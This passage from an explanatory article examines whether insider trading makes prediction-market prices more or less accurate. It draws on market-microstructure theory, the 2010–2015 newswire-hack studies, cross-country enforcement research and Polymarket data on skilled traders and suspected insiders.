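The same study suggests that informed trading can also harm accuracy by discouraging others from selling overpriced Yes contracts. In the typical single-name market, buyers paid 4.5 percentage points more for Yes than the frequency of Yes outcomes justified. In broad-based markets the gap was 0.2 points. An error that large and consistent should attract traders who sell Yes in every market. Across 14,988 single-name markets, selling only to Yes buyers would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what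 market makers earned by taking both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The worst losses all came in markets where the event happened, and some were to buyers who had known that it would.

The risk of trading against an insider probably discourages the people who would otherwise correct the price. I would not attribute all of the 4.5 points to this, since people may be more hopeful about celebrities than about inflation. But if it does discourage them, insiders can make a market's price worse even when the market keeps its traders and its narrow spreads.

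### Research that nobody does

Insiders can also discourage outsiders from doing their own research. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty made this argument about shares in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices* (1992). Outsiders have less reason to pay for research if they expect an insider to have already taken much of the profit. If they give up, only the insider has the information, and without competitors he or she has no reason to trade on it quickly.

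In Kyle's example from earlier, the contract starts at 50 cents, and a lone insider halves the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.125. Now suppose analysts can each pay $105 for research that removes 90% of the uncertainty. Without an insider, two of them will buy it, because each expects to make $112 by trading. A third would not, since three would make only $68 each. The two analysts' competing trades bring the squared error down to 0.10.

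If the analysts know that an insider is trading, even an analyst who was the only one to buy the research would expect to make just $100, so nobody buys it. The insider trades alone and sparingly, and the squared error of the price is 0.125. Although she knows more than the analysts would have known, the price is less accurate than if they had traded instead.

The result is sensitive to what research costs:

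| Cost of the research | Analysts, no insider | Squared error | Analysts alongside an insider | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4 | 0.070 | 3 | 0.061 |
| $105 | 2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.125 |
| $150 | 1 | 0.138 | 0 | 0.125 |

An insider makes prices worse when research is moderately expensive, because she then replaces several competing researchers. When research is cheap, most analysts keep doing it, and her information adds to theirs. When it is very expensive, few would have done it even without her. Fishman and Hagerty likewise claimed that insider trading makes prices less efficient only in certain circumstances.

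The example leaves out two things that would make the loss bigger. First, its analysts all reach the same conclusion, but real analysts make different mistakes that partly cancel out, and they could also contradict an insider whose memo was out of date. Second, analysts often can't tell which contracts have insiders, so someone who has lost money to insiders a few times may stop researching hot dogs altogether, including the contracts where nobody had a memo.

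Samuel and colleagues apply the argument to prediction markets and conclude that trading on misappropriated information can improve accuracy for a while but harm it in the longer run. They base this conclusion on the theory and don't measure the research that people gave up.

### Secrets that last longer

A person who can profit from a secret has a reason to keep it. Kyle's insider spreads her purchases over time, and Samuel and colleagues add that this also makes her harder to detect. Trading gradually works only while nobody else knows the secret.

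Suppose Costco's managers decide on Monday to raise the price of the hot dog and could announce it that day. The executive in charge delays the announcement until Saturday and buys a few Yes contracts every day, which moves the closing price to 45, 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents from Monday to Friday. The average squared error over those five days is 0.12. If she had kept the secret and not traded, the price would have stayed at 30 cents and the error would have been 0.49. If she had announced the decision on Monday, the error would have been close to zero.

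Whether her trading improved the price depends on which of these would otherwise have happened. Silence is usually the right comparison for an ordinary employee, who doesn't control when the announcement is made, but it may not be for an executive or a minister who chooses the date. Even the employee has a reason not to tell a reporter or a colleague until she has finished buying, which weakens Hanson's comparison between insider traders and people who talk to the press.

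### Too much enforcement and too little

Lax rules against insider trading may drive away the people informed traders need to trade with, while strict rules keep information out of the price. In a model Balbinder Singh Gill proposed in June 2026, accuracy first rises and then falls as enforcement against insiders tightens.

The example of the 900 bettors is much simpler than a full model of enforcement, but it produces a curve of the same shape. Suppose that tighter enforcement reduces the number of insiders who dare to trade, that the answer is Yes, and that the bettors' random orders cancel out:

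| Insiders who trade | Bettors who stay | Opening spread | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | no trading | 50 cents |
| 100 | 558 | 15 cents | almost $1 |
| 50 | 761 | 6 cents | almost $1 |
| 20 | 848 | 2 cents | 72 cents |
| 0 | 900 | none | 50 cents |

A little enforcement keeps this market from failing, but with a lot of it, trading stays active while prices carry no information. Bettors do best in the last row, where they lose no money on average.

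The position of the peak depends on numbers that are hard to obtain. If the bettors would tolerate losses of up to 40 cents instead of 20, the market would survive about 340 insiders instead of 114, and enforcement would help little until the number of insiders was far higher. Gill's model has the same limitation. It can show that there is a best level of enforcement, but not what that level is for a real market, or whether Kalshi and Polymarket are now above or below it.

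The example also treats everyone who knows the answer alike, while real rules try to deter only some of them. Rules that work well deter the employee with the memo but not the analyst, who may even do more research, while clumsy rules deter both. Samuel and colleagues point to limits on how much one person may hold, which cap what an insider can make. If the limits are too low, a trader who has paid for a private poll can't earn back its cost.

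### Do smaller crowds forecast worse?

All these arguments assume that a market's forecasts become less accurate when traders leave. This is hard to test, because an inaccurate market may attract traders hoping to profit from its mistakes, and because popular events may be harder or easier to predict than obscure ones. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) uses the sporting calendar to get around these problems.

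The Queen's Club tennis tournament, held in London every June, clashes in even years with the football World Cup or European Championship, which draws bettors away. Brown and Yang compared even and odd years using 271 matches from 2008 to 2013 and more than 13 million second-by-second prices from the betting exchange Betfair.

In the football years, trades were 18% less frequent before matches and 15% less frequent during them, though the average bet was about the same size. Prices were also less accurate. The average gap between price and outcome before a match was 0.37 in football years and 0.33 in the others, and during play it was 0.35 and 0.30. Brown and Yang also found that pre-match prices ranked a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser 80% of the time in football years, when the crowd was smaller, and 89% of the time in the others.

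The smaller crowd in the football years was better calibrated, however. With the larger crowd, favourites won more often than their prices implied and longshots less often, and this bias was smaller with the smaller crowd. But the smaller crowd's prices separated winners from losers less well.

The result is less secure than it may seem, because the 13 million prices come from only six tournaments of about 45 matches each. A summer with several upsets would raise the error of even the best possible price. Brown and Yang checked that top players were about as common in both sets of years, but they couldn't check for luck. Each match also seems to enter the data twice, once for each player, and their statistical tests treat the two as separate evidence. Other studies of betting markets have reached different conclusions. One that Brown and Yang cite found that football prices at weekends were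 less accurate when trading was cheaper.

They also can't tell why the larger crowd did better. More bettors may bring more knowledge, or they may bring more money for others to win, which would make it worthwhile to study players' records, build models or sit beside the court and bet before television viewers have seen the point. Only the second explanation fits the theory of informed trading, in which uninformed traders matter because their losses pay for research.

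The bettors who left the Queen's Club tennis markets did so to watch football. Traders who leave a market for fear of insiders might be a different group, perhaps those who have noticed that they are losing. If they are mostly optimists who overpay for Yes, the price could even improve for a time after they leave. Still, the tennis study shows that a fairly modest fall in trading may be enough to affect prices, which theory alone cannot establish.

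### What the people who leave would lose

Defenders of informed trading can also reply that frightening off casual bettors does them little harm. By contrast, someone who is afraid to buy shares may miss decades of returns on their savings, and companies find it harder to raise money. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, argue that prediction markets neither finance companies nor hold people's retirement savings, and that they benefit society through the information in their prices. They would therefore leave lawfully informed traders alone but keep the existing rules against breaches of confidence.

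On that view, a recreational bettor who gives up loses little besides some entertainment, and may well end up richer. The Wall Street Journal found that the average buyer of Yes lost about 11% of the stake in more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on what people would say. People who use event contracts to insure themselves would lose more by leaving, but Macey and Enriques think that so far most hedgers use ordinary options and futures, because prediction markets are too thin.

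This is a good answer to the complaint that insiders are unfair to bettors, but not to Zitzewitz's objection, which is about accuracy. If the price is the only valuable thing the market produces, bettors matter because their losses help pay for it, and their departure would most hurt the people who read the price but never trade.

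## What happened to share prices when traders bought hacked press releases?

To measure how far a stolen secret moves a price, a researcher has to know what the secret was, when traders had it, and what the price would have done without their trades. In prediction markets, at least one of these is usually unknown. The best evidence comes from the stock market, where hackers sold stolen company press releases to traders for about five years.

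### The newswire hacks

American companies usually announce their quarterly profits after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. They send the press release several hours earlier to a newswire, a firm that distributes announcements to investors and the media. From 2010 to 2015, hackers in Ukraine and Russia broke into the three largest newswires, Business Wire, Marketwired and PR Newswire, and copied unpublished releases. The hackers sold the releases to traders, who bought a company's shares when its profits were better than expected and bet against them when profits were worse.

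The traders sent the hackers "shopping lists" of companies and paid them partly with a share of the profits, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Hacker Sentenced To 30 Months In Prison* (2017). They sometimes had less than an hour to trade. On May 1, 2013, a newswire received a release in which a company cut its forecasts. The newswire published it 36 minutes later, but traders had begun betting against the shares 10 minutes after it arrived and made $511,000, according to the US stock market regulator, the SEC (2015).

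The SEC charged 32 defendants and put the illegal profits at more than $100 million. Prosecutors brought criminal cases against a smaller group and put the profits at about $30 million. Vitaly Korchevsky, a former hedge fund manager and Baptist pastor, received five years in prison and had to forfeit $14.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

### Comparing companies with themselves

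Studies of insider trading usually rely on prosecuted cases, which makes it hard to measure how much insiders affect prices. Insiders choose which company to trade and when, so the price might have moved on those days anyway. Prosecutors also tend to notice trades that came before large price moves, so these samples make insiders look more influential than they are.

Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, avoided both problems by using the breaches themselves. The hackers could read Marketwired's releases from the start of 2010 to the end of 2013, PR Newswire's on and off from 2010 to 2012, and Business Wire's for half of 2015. A company typically uses only one newswire, so the hackers could read its earnings release in some quarters but not others.

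The study compares how a company's shares reacted to earnings news in the two kinds of quarter, while allowing for anything that affected all companies in the same quarter, such as a market panic. This difference-in-differences design isolates the effect of the hacks because a newswire's security is unrelated to whether its customers' earnings will be surprising. Companies on a breached newswire tended to be smaller, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared each company with itself. The size of the earnings surprises and the number of analysts following the company were also about the same in both kinds of quarter.

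The study has several versions, and the most detailed figures come from a draft, *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019), and lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2026). The slides cover 43,687 earnings announcements, slightly fewer than the draft, but include more of the trades described in court records.

### How much of the news reached the price early

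The study measures an earnings surprise as the difference between a company's actual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast, divided by the share price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and it earns 50 cents a share more than analysts expected, a surprise of 1%. Based on the slides' figures, the shares would normally rise by about 1.43% overnight, or 71 cents. In quarters when the hackers could read the release, the shares would rise by only 1.21%, or 61 cents.

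The overnight reaction was about 15% smaller when the hackers had seen the release. By the end of the next day, though, the shares had moved by the same total amount whether or not the hackers had seen it. Trading by the hackers' customers had brought part of the move forward to the previous afternoon.

The timing supports this explanation. Companies usually sent their releases to the newswires in the late morning or early afternoon, so the hackers had little to sell before noon. In Akey and colleagues' draft, price moves on the afternoon before the announcement predicted the earnings surprise about three times as strongly when the hackers had access, while morning price moves predicted it no better than usual.

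The 15% estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1% to 29% on the slides, so the study is much better evidence that the trades moved prices in the right direction than of how far they moved them.

The effect also appeared only in some shares. In the draft, it was 20% or more for companies with above-average ownership by large investors, whose shares are cheaper to trade, and for companies that at least five analysts followed. For the rest, there was little sign of an effect. The hackers' customers had good reasons to be selective, because they knew the earnings but had to guess how other investors would react, which is easier when many analysts have published forecasts. The published study examined the numbers in each release and used machine learning to measure the tone of the text. The traders used both, and preferred releases in which the tone matched the numbers.

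### Where the 50% comes from

A University of Toronto article about the study, *Insider trading and the impact of privately-obtained information on investments* (Martineau, Akey and Gregoire), reports that prices had absorbed up to 50% of the news early. The 15% figure describes a different set of announcements.

The 15% is an average over every announcement the hackers could have read, including many that perhaps nobody traded on. The 50% is the highest figure for announcements in the SEC's cases, where the researchers know somebody traded. The slides report 724 such announcements, up from 385 in the 2019 draft.

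For this reason, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, a summary by the same researchers, describes the 15% as a lower bound on the trades' effect. The 50% is closer to an upper bound, because the SEC presumably chose the cases it was most likely to win. Even in those cases, the effect could be much smaller. On October 17, 2013, traders with the stolen release bought shares in Align Technology. The share price stayed between $43 and $46 all day and closed at $57.98 the next day, so at most $3 of the $15 rise, or a fifth, could have come before the announcement.

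If prices absorbed half of the news whenever someone traded on a stolen release, and none otherwise, an average of 15% across all the releases would mean that people traded on about 30% of them. The hackers had access to about 9,000 releases, so the 724 known cases are only 8%. Trading by the more than 100 people who bought releases on a black-market website could explain some of the gap between 30% and 8%, but the 15% figure is too uncertain for us to estimate how much.

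The average share is also half in Kyle's model with a single round of trading, the version that best fits traders who have only a few hours to act.

### How other traders reacted

Market makers noticed unusual activity. On afternoons when the hackers had access, share trading was about 3.5% heavier than usual, and traders paid slightly more than usual over the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. This extra cost was only about 3% of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the usual differences between announcements. But it is an average over all the exposed announcements, and market makers probably responded more strongly to actual trades on stolen news.

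Akey and colleagues also looked at only the extra trading that resulted from the hacks, in a calculation they left out of the article. Heavier trading usually comes with narrower spreads, but this extra trading came with wider ones, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. The market makers can't have known about the theft and were presumably reacting to the unusual orders.

Market makers may not have lost much. In seven cases where court records show when the traders bought and sold, total buying and selling in the market almost balanced by the end of the day. The draft's interpretation is that market makers had closed the positions they had taken on. If so, most of the traders' profits came from other investors, such as someone who sold Align at $45 that afternoon, before it closed near $58 the next day.

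The 2019 draft also reports that professional traders followed the hackers' customers and amplified their effect on prices. Most of those customers were small investors using personal accounts. Professional trading normally tracks small investors' trading more closely in the afternoon than in the morning, and this increase was nearly twice as large on days when the hackers had access. In the Align case, total trading also rose by more than the traders' own orders could account for.

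This finding deserves less weight than the 15% figure. The researchers called the evidence "somewhat speculative" in their blog summary, and the finding appears in neither the published article's abstract nor the 2026 slides. The measure also doesn't distinguish purchases from sales, so it can't show whether the professionals were buying or selling. A market maker who sells to a hacker's customer and then buys the same number of shares elsewhere to cover the sale would produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

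### Does an insider's order move the price more than anyone else's?

Before the newswire study, the best-known evidence came from Lisa Meulbroek's *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992), which examined 320 cases that the SEC brought in the 1980s. It found that on days when insiders traded, the share price moved by 3% on average, after allowing for movements in the market as a whole. Share prices often climb in the weeks before a takeover announcement, and almost half of that rise came on days when insiders were trading.

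Supporters of legal insider trading cited these results, but Chakravarty and McConnell (1999), in *Does Insider Trading Really Move Stock Prices?*, objected that the studies compared insiders' buying with ordinary days instead of with other people's buying. Heavy buying by anyone tends to raise a price. To separate the effect of inside information from the effect of buying, they used the records of Ivan Boesky, a speculator who bought 1.7 million shares of the food company Carnation in the summer of 1984 after an investment banker told him that Nestlé planned to take it over. The price rose from $59.75 to $75.50 before Nestlé announced an offer of $83. Hour by hour, Boesky's purchases did not move the price detectably more than other people's. Chakravarty and McConnell favoured legalising insider trading, but concluded that the earlier studies did not support legalisation.

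Their result is a good reason to be cautious about Meulbroek's numbers, but it doesn't show that insiders leave prices no more accurate. In Kyle's model, market makers can't tell who sent an order, so an insider's order moves the price exactly as much as a random order of the same size. The insider's order makes the price more accurate because it is always in the right direction, while random orders are wrong about half the time. Carnation is also a single case, and some of the other buying may have been a response to Boesky's, since investors known as "Boesky watchers" tried to follow what he was doing.

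The newswire study compares prices with and without the theft, so it doesn't need to identify which orders came from insiders. That makes it stronger evidence than either of the older studies.

### What happened when countries began to prosecute

None of these studies shows whether prices stay accurate once everybody expects insiders to be trading. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing countries before and after they began enforcing insider trading laws.

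Bhattacharya and Daouk's *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Before 1990, 34 had laws and 9 had prosecuted. Passing a law made no difference to the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding shares, but it fell significantly after the first prosecution. *The cost of inequity* (2000), an Economist article about an early version of the study, put the reduction at 5%.

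Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) found in *When No Law is Better than a Good Law* that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed an insider trading law but did not enforce it. So investors seem to care whether insider trading really stops.

However, the cost of equity measures how willing investors are to buy shares, not how accurate the prices are. Investors who no longer fear insiders may accept a lower return even if prices have become less informative. Countries that start prosecuting may also be improving their courts and company reporting. Bhattacharya and Daouk allowed for several such factors, including other shareholder protection laws, but nobody can allow for all of them.

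Fernandes and Ferreira (2009), in *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, tried to measure accuracy more directly. For 48 countries between 1980 and 2003, they calculated how much of each share's movement was specific to the company, meaning that the local and American stock markets couldn't explain it. The more traders know about individual companies, the less shares should rise and fall together. The company-specific part ranged from 27% in Sri Lanka to 81% in the United States.

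In developed countries, it rose after the first prosecution. A country that started at 58% would reach about 64%, according to estimates that control for wealth, the number of listed companies and other national differences. Emerging markets showed no significant improvement, and possibly a decline.

Fernandes and Ferreira attribute the difference to whether outsiders can replace the information that insiders had supplied. In countries with good courts and reliable accounts, outsiders respond to enforcement by doing more research, as Fishman and Hagerty's theory suggests, and their trades more than replace the lost information. In countries without these, insiders had been supplying much of the information in prices, and few others could replace them. The cost of equity fell in emerging markets too, so investors there still benefited, but apparently because they were safer from insiders,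 not because prices had become more accurate.

Company-specific movement could also be noise, since trading on baseless rumours will move a share separately from the market without making its price more accurate. Fernandes and Ferreira therefore checked whether share prices became better at predicting companies' later earnings after enforcement. Prices did in developed markets, but not in emerging ones.

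Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2023) conclude in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* that enforcement in the United States deters insiders but can also make prices less informative. They studied 530 SEC investigations and two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. When the risk was higher, insiders traded less aggressively and saved their trades for more valuable tips. These findings don't necessarily contradict Fernandes and Ferreira, because a prosecution can keep one secret out of the price this week and still encourage outside research over several years.

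### From shares to event contracts

The newswire study applies most directly to a single trade on accurate stolen information. Such a trade should also move the price of an event contract in the right direction. If the Costco contract rose by 15% of the distance from 30 cents to $1, it would reach 40.5 cents and its squared error would fall from 0.49 to 0.35. If it rose by half the distance, it would reach 65 cents and its squared error would fall to 0.12. But there are reasons to expect a larger effect in prediction markets, and reasons to expect a smaller one.

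A trader with a stolen memo about the hot dog's price has an easier job than one with a stolen earnings release. She doesn't have to guess how investors will react, because the contract pays $1 if the price rises. She can also profit just as easily from bad news, by buying No. The hackers' customers could not always do that. In the draft, the shares of smaller companies moved ahead of good news but not bad news, possibly because they were hard to bet against. Both differences should make people with stolen information trade more aggressively on event contracts than on shares.

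The hackers' customers chose large companies whose shares they could buy in quantity without moving the price much. Traders can't do that with most event contracts outside sport, so a small theft could have a large effect on the price but earn little money. Professional hackers may therefore ignore such markets, while an employee who happens to see a memo might still trade on it.

Stock market makers could also pass their positions on to other traders before the news came out. The evidence suggests that market makers on Kalshi and Polymarket mostly hold theirs until the event is decided, so they bear the loss themselves and have more reason to leave if such losses happen often.

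The hackers' trades improved prices for only a few hours, because the companies were going to publish their earnings that evening. In markets on events with no fixed announcement date, trading on a secret could improve the price for weeks. But the secret could also turn out to be wrong. An earnings release is a finished document, while a hacker who reads a minister's email may find a plan that the minister later abandons.

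The most important difference from prediction markets is that investors did not know about the theft. Analysts had no reason to stop their research, and small investors had no reason to stop trading. The newswire study therefore can't show what either group would do if they expected stolen press releases to be on sale every quarter. Prediction market traders have read many news stories about insiders and may already be adjusting.

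The comparisons between countries come closer to that question, but their clearest result is about the cost of raising money, and event contracts don't raise money. Fernandes and Ferreira's explanation for the gap between developed and emerging markets may be more useful. If it holds for event contracts, keeping insiders out should do the least damage where outsiders can do good research, as with inflation or an election. In a market on whether a chief executive will resign next week, there may be nobody to take the insiders' place.

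## Who makes prediction market prices accurate?

Polymarket's public ledger records every trade, so researchers can look for the accounts that push its prices toward the truth. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, finance researchers at London Business School and Yale, did this using 2023 to 2025 data on about 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading. They conclude that about 3% of accounts do most of the price discovery, while the majority supply most of the volume and the losses that pay for that price discovery. Likely insiders are a tiny group.

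### Separating skill from luck

Profit alone is a poor measure of skill. Among 1.72 million accounts, thousands will do well by chance, and one winning longshot bet can put an account near the top of the rankings. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts were skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the test Gómez-Cram and colleagues used to identify skilled winners. They kept the market, size, price and time of each account's trades but randomized the direction, so a purchase might become a sale. They drew one direction per event, so a trader who had bought both "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" would have both bets reversed or neither. They repeated this 10,000 times for each account and classed it as a skilled winner if fewer than 5% of the randomized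 versions earned at least as much as the real account.

Suppose an account stakes the same amount at 50 cents on each of ten unrelated events. If it gets nine right, it counts as skilled, because only about 1% of the randomly redrawn versions of its record do at least as well. With eight right, that share rises to about 5.5%, and the account counts as lucky.

| Group | Share of accounts | Share of all gains |
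|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners and market makers | 3.2% | just over 30% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | about 69% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | none |
| Unskilled losers, who did worse than a coin | 6.4% | none |

"Lucky" means only that the test can't rule out luck. Many of these winners may have known something but traded too rarely for the test to detect it.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues then checked whether skill lasts by classifying accounts on some of the events and testing them again on events they had held back. Of the accounts that looked skilled the first time, 44% did so again, compared with roughly 10% in published studies of mutual fund managers. The researchers chose the held-back events at random, so both sets came from the same years. The 44% is good evidence that these accounts had an edge in 2023 to 2025, but weaker evidence that they will still have one in 2027.

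The test also seems to pass too many people who bet on near-certainties. Suppose an account with no information buys No at 95 cents, a fair price, in 20 unrelated markets. It has about a 36% chance of winning all 20 bets, making 5 cents on each. Reversing any of those trades would turn a 5-cent gain into a 5-cent loss, so almost none of the redrawn versions do as well, and the test counts the account as skilled. It would also have a 36% chance of passing again on another 20 markets, which isn't far below 44%.

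Accounts that bet on near-certainties at fair prices can't explain the whole result, because their orders wouldn't predict the next price change, and the skilled accounts' orders did. But the skilled group may well be smaller than 3%.

### What the skilled accounts know

Macey and Enriques, citing the June 2026 revision of the study, report that the average skilled account traded in 78 markets. Skilled traders might process public data faster than others, react sooner to news, or bet against other traders' habitual mistakes. Some look for related contracts with inconsistent prices. If one contract puts a candidate's chance of winning at 60% and another puts her party's chance at 55%, a trader can profit without any opinion about the election.

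The crowd accounts for about 70% of trading volume but contributes almost none of the information. Macey and Enriques call this the purest observed case of Grossman and Stiglitz's theory, in which uninformed traders' losses fund other traders' search for information. The typical member of the crowd seems to lose little. Pew Research Center found that over six weeks the average Polymarket trader spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2, although 9% of users lost more than $1,000.

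The crowd includes large bettors as well as small ones. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), based on 1.14 billion Polymarket transaction records, attributes 79.2% of the money in the market to the top 1% of wallets. If skilled accounts and market makers handle only about 30% of the volume, many of the largest accounts must belong to the crowd, so a big bet is weak evidence that the bettor knows something.

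Macey and Enriques go further and say that the skilled minority trades on public information. The breadth of its trading supports them, since these accounts bet on an average of 78 events and nobody has leaks about that many unrelated events. But the average could hide some accounts with a regular private source. An employee of a cryptocurrency exchange who sees every decision to list a new coin could bet on dozens of them and look just like a skilled analyst. Nechepurenko points out that the test can't distinguish the two, and that Gómez-Cram and colleagues gave no separate skill results for sport, politics and cryptocurrency, which together make up about 90% of the volume. Skill in basketball markets probably means reading injury news quickly, but in markets on wars it might mean having private information.

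### How the researchers looked for insiders

The test for skill can't detect someone who trades on one secret. If an account has bet on a single event, each redraw either wins or loses, so half of the redraws do as well as the real account and it counts as lucky however large its profit. An account that is always right needs five events before fewer than 5% of the redraws match it. Gómez-Cram and colleagues also limited their main analysis to accounts that had traded in at least ten events. An official who opens an account, bets on one secret decision and never trades again will therefore be missing from the 3%.

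They looked for these people with a separate rule, which they changed between versions of the paper. In April 2026 they flagged an account if it met all of these conditions:

- its owner opened it within seven days before an event and stopped trading once the event was resolved;
- it traded only in that event;
- it traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000.

This produced 1,950 accounts. Their average profit was about $15,000 but the median was $2,758, so a small number of them made most of the money.

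The June revision identified suspected insiders by their implausibly strong records in markets where insiders are likely, suspicious timing, and willingness to buy at almost any price. It flagged 967 accounts, about half as many as before. These accounts made up about 0.2% of the $13.76 billion in trading volume, or about $28 million, and 1.3% of profits. Insiders appeared in only 6% of markets.

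Rules like these flag some traders who have no inside information and miss some insiders. The April rule would flag someone who hears about Polymarket during a crisis, makes one good bet and loses interest, or a professional who opens a new account for each event to hide his strategy. It would miss an insider who uses an old account, makes $900, or acts on a plan that is later cancelled. The June rule requires a strong record, which makes it harder to catch someone who has inside information only once. The estimate of 967 accounts could therefore be too high or too low, and the halving between April and June shows how much the count depends on the definition.

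### Did the suspected insiders improve prices?

The best available answer comes from the April version and its 1,950 accounts. When these accounts bought more than they sold, the price tended to rise in the next period and the event was more likely to happen. The link to the outcome was very strong, with a t-statistic of 8.65, and the link to the next price change was weaker, at 2.54. A t-statistic above about 2 is usually considered unlikely to be chance.

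Those results look stronger than they are because of how the researchers selected accounts. An account got onto the list only if it had made at least $1,000, so the researchers had already excluded suspects who bet on the wrong outcome. It was almost inevitable that the remaining accounts had mostly bet on the right one. The same selection probably inflates the price result too.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues' other finding is more informative: they found no significant effect on how close prices were to the truth when these accounts traded more. That is surprising, since choosing only winners should have made an improvement easier to find. Perhaps the accounts were too small to matter, other traders pushed the price back, or there were too few cases to measure an effect. The result doesn't prove that insiders leave prices unchanged, and the newswire study gives good reason to think that their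 trades push prices in the right direction. But if insiders were an important source of accuracy on Polymarket, the effect should have appeared in this test.

### Accuracy without insiders

One way to check the result is to see how accurate prices are in markets where insiders have little information to add, such as Kalshi's economic markets. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, that prices in these markets were about as accurate as professional forecasts, or better.

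Polymarket's prices also predict interest rate decisions well. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) looked at 51 decisions by five central banks, and one day ahead the prices pointed to the right outcome every time. This is an easy test because central banks hint at their decisions beforehand, but it shows that a market can be very accurate without leaks.

The staff who prepare a company's accounts know its earnings before the public does. Gómez-Cram wrote in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that Polymarket's prices one day before the announcement correctly forecast whether a company would beat expectations 78% of the time, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Some of that advantage could come from leaks. But the prices were still wrong more than one time in five, even though people inside each company already knew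 the result. Most of them evidently don't trade, or don't trade enough to move the price to the correct side of 50 cents.

A price can also look accurate because traders have copied it from another market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the political leanings of Kalshi's traders did not distort its prices. But those prices followed Polymarket, the betting exchange Betfair and the bookmakers so closely that the paper could not determine which market had found the price first. A leak that moves a price on Polymarket could therefore move Kalshi's within minutes, through traders who know only that the two prices differ.

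### Longshots

Leaks do little to correct the best-known error in prediction market prices. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers* (2026). Prices were informative and became more accurate as the event approached, but cheap contracts won much less often than their prices implied, while expensive ones won slightly more often. Economists call this error the favourite–longshot bias, and it also appears in racetrack betting.

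As a hypothetical example, suppose contracts priced at 5 cents pay out 3 times in 100. Someone who buys 100 of them spends $5 and gets back $3 on average, a loss of 40%. The trader on the other side buys No at 95 cents and gets back 97 cents on average, a gain of about 2%. Bürgi and colleagues found that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances are enough to produce this pattern.

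Insiders have little reason to correct the prices of longshots. An insider who knows that an unlikely event will happen can buy Yes at 5 cents and get back 20 times her money, but if she knows that it won't happen, she can only buy No at 95 cents and make about 5%, which is hardly worth risking her job for. Most longshots lose, so the secrets that would correct their prices usually offer only the smaller return. That leaves patient traders to correct these prices by selling thousands of longshots for a small return on each, as some of the skilled accounts seem to do.

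### Whether and when

Polymarket has advertised that its prices are right about 90% of the time a month before resolution, where "right" means on the correct side of 50 cents. But 74% of its settled Yes/No markets ended in No, so someone who always predicted No would be right 74% of the time without ever warning of an event. Fan and colleagues therefore applied a more demanding test by asking how often prices were at 50 cents or more before events that did happen.

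One study used all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026 and identified 208 unscheduled events in armed conflicts, such as air strikes. It dated each event by its first public report. One day before that report, prices correctly predicted only 56% of the events.

The price of a contract on an event happening by a certain date depends on both whether the event will happen and when. On February 21, 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract on a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents and the contract on a strike by December 31 traded at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely, but if one came by December 31, they saw only a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) that it would come in the next week.

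Fan and colleagues used this to split the profit on each trade. Let *p* be the price of the contract, *π* the price of the contract with the latest deadline, and *G* = *p*/*π*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens by the contract's own deadline and *Y* be 1 if it happens by the latest one, and 0 otherwise. Then the profit on one Yes contract is the sum of two parts:

- profit from knowing whether = *G* × (*Y* − *π*)
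- profit from knowing when = *Y* × (*y* − *G*)

A person who bought the February 28 contract at 20 cents made 80 cents. About 7 cents of that came from correctly predicting a strike (0.27 × 0.25), and 73 cents from correctly predicting its date. A person who bought the December 31 contract at 75 cents made 25 cents, all of it from correctly predicting a strike.

A leaked military plan contains a date, which newspaper readers usually can't work out. If many traders had such plans, prices should contain a lot of information about timing. Fan and colleagues measured this by comparing prices with a forecast that used the market's probability that an event would happen but spread it evenly over the remaining days. Only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. A small group of large accounts earned most of the profits from betting on dates, which could mean good judgement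 or good sources. But once the current price was taken into account, no group's trades helped to predict whether an event would happen within days.

These results are consistent with insiders being rare, but they don't rule out important ones. Because the method counts only prices above 50 cents, a leak that moved a contract from 5 cents to 40 would count as a miss, even though it would be very informative. The method also averages over hundreds of events, which can easily hide a few well-informed bets.

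### What share of the accuracy comes from leaks

Nobody has directly measured how much insiders affect Polymarket's average accuracy, but a rough calculation is possible. If insiders traded in 6% of markets and moved the price halfway to the truth in each, they would cut the squared error in those markets by three quarters. Halfway is the top of the range in the newswire study. If those markets were otherwise typical, average squared error across Polymarket would be about 4.5% lower than without insiders.

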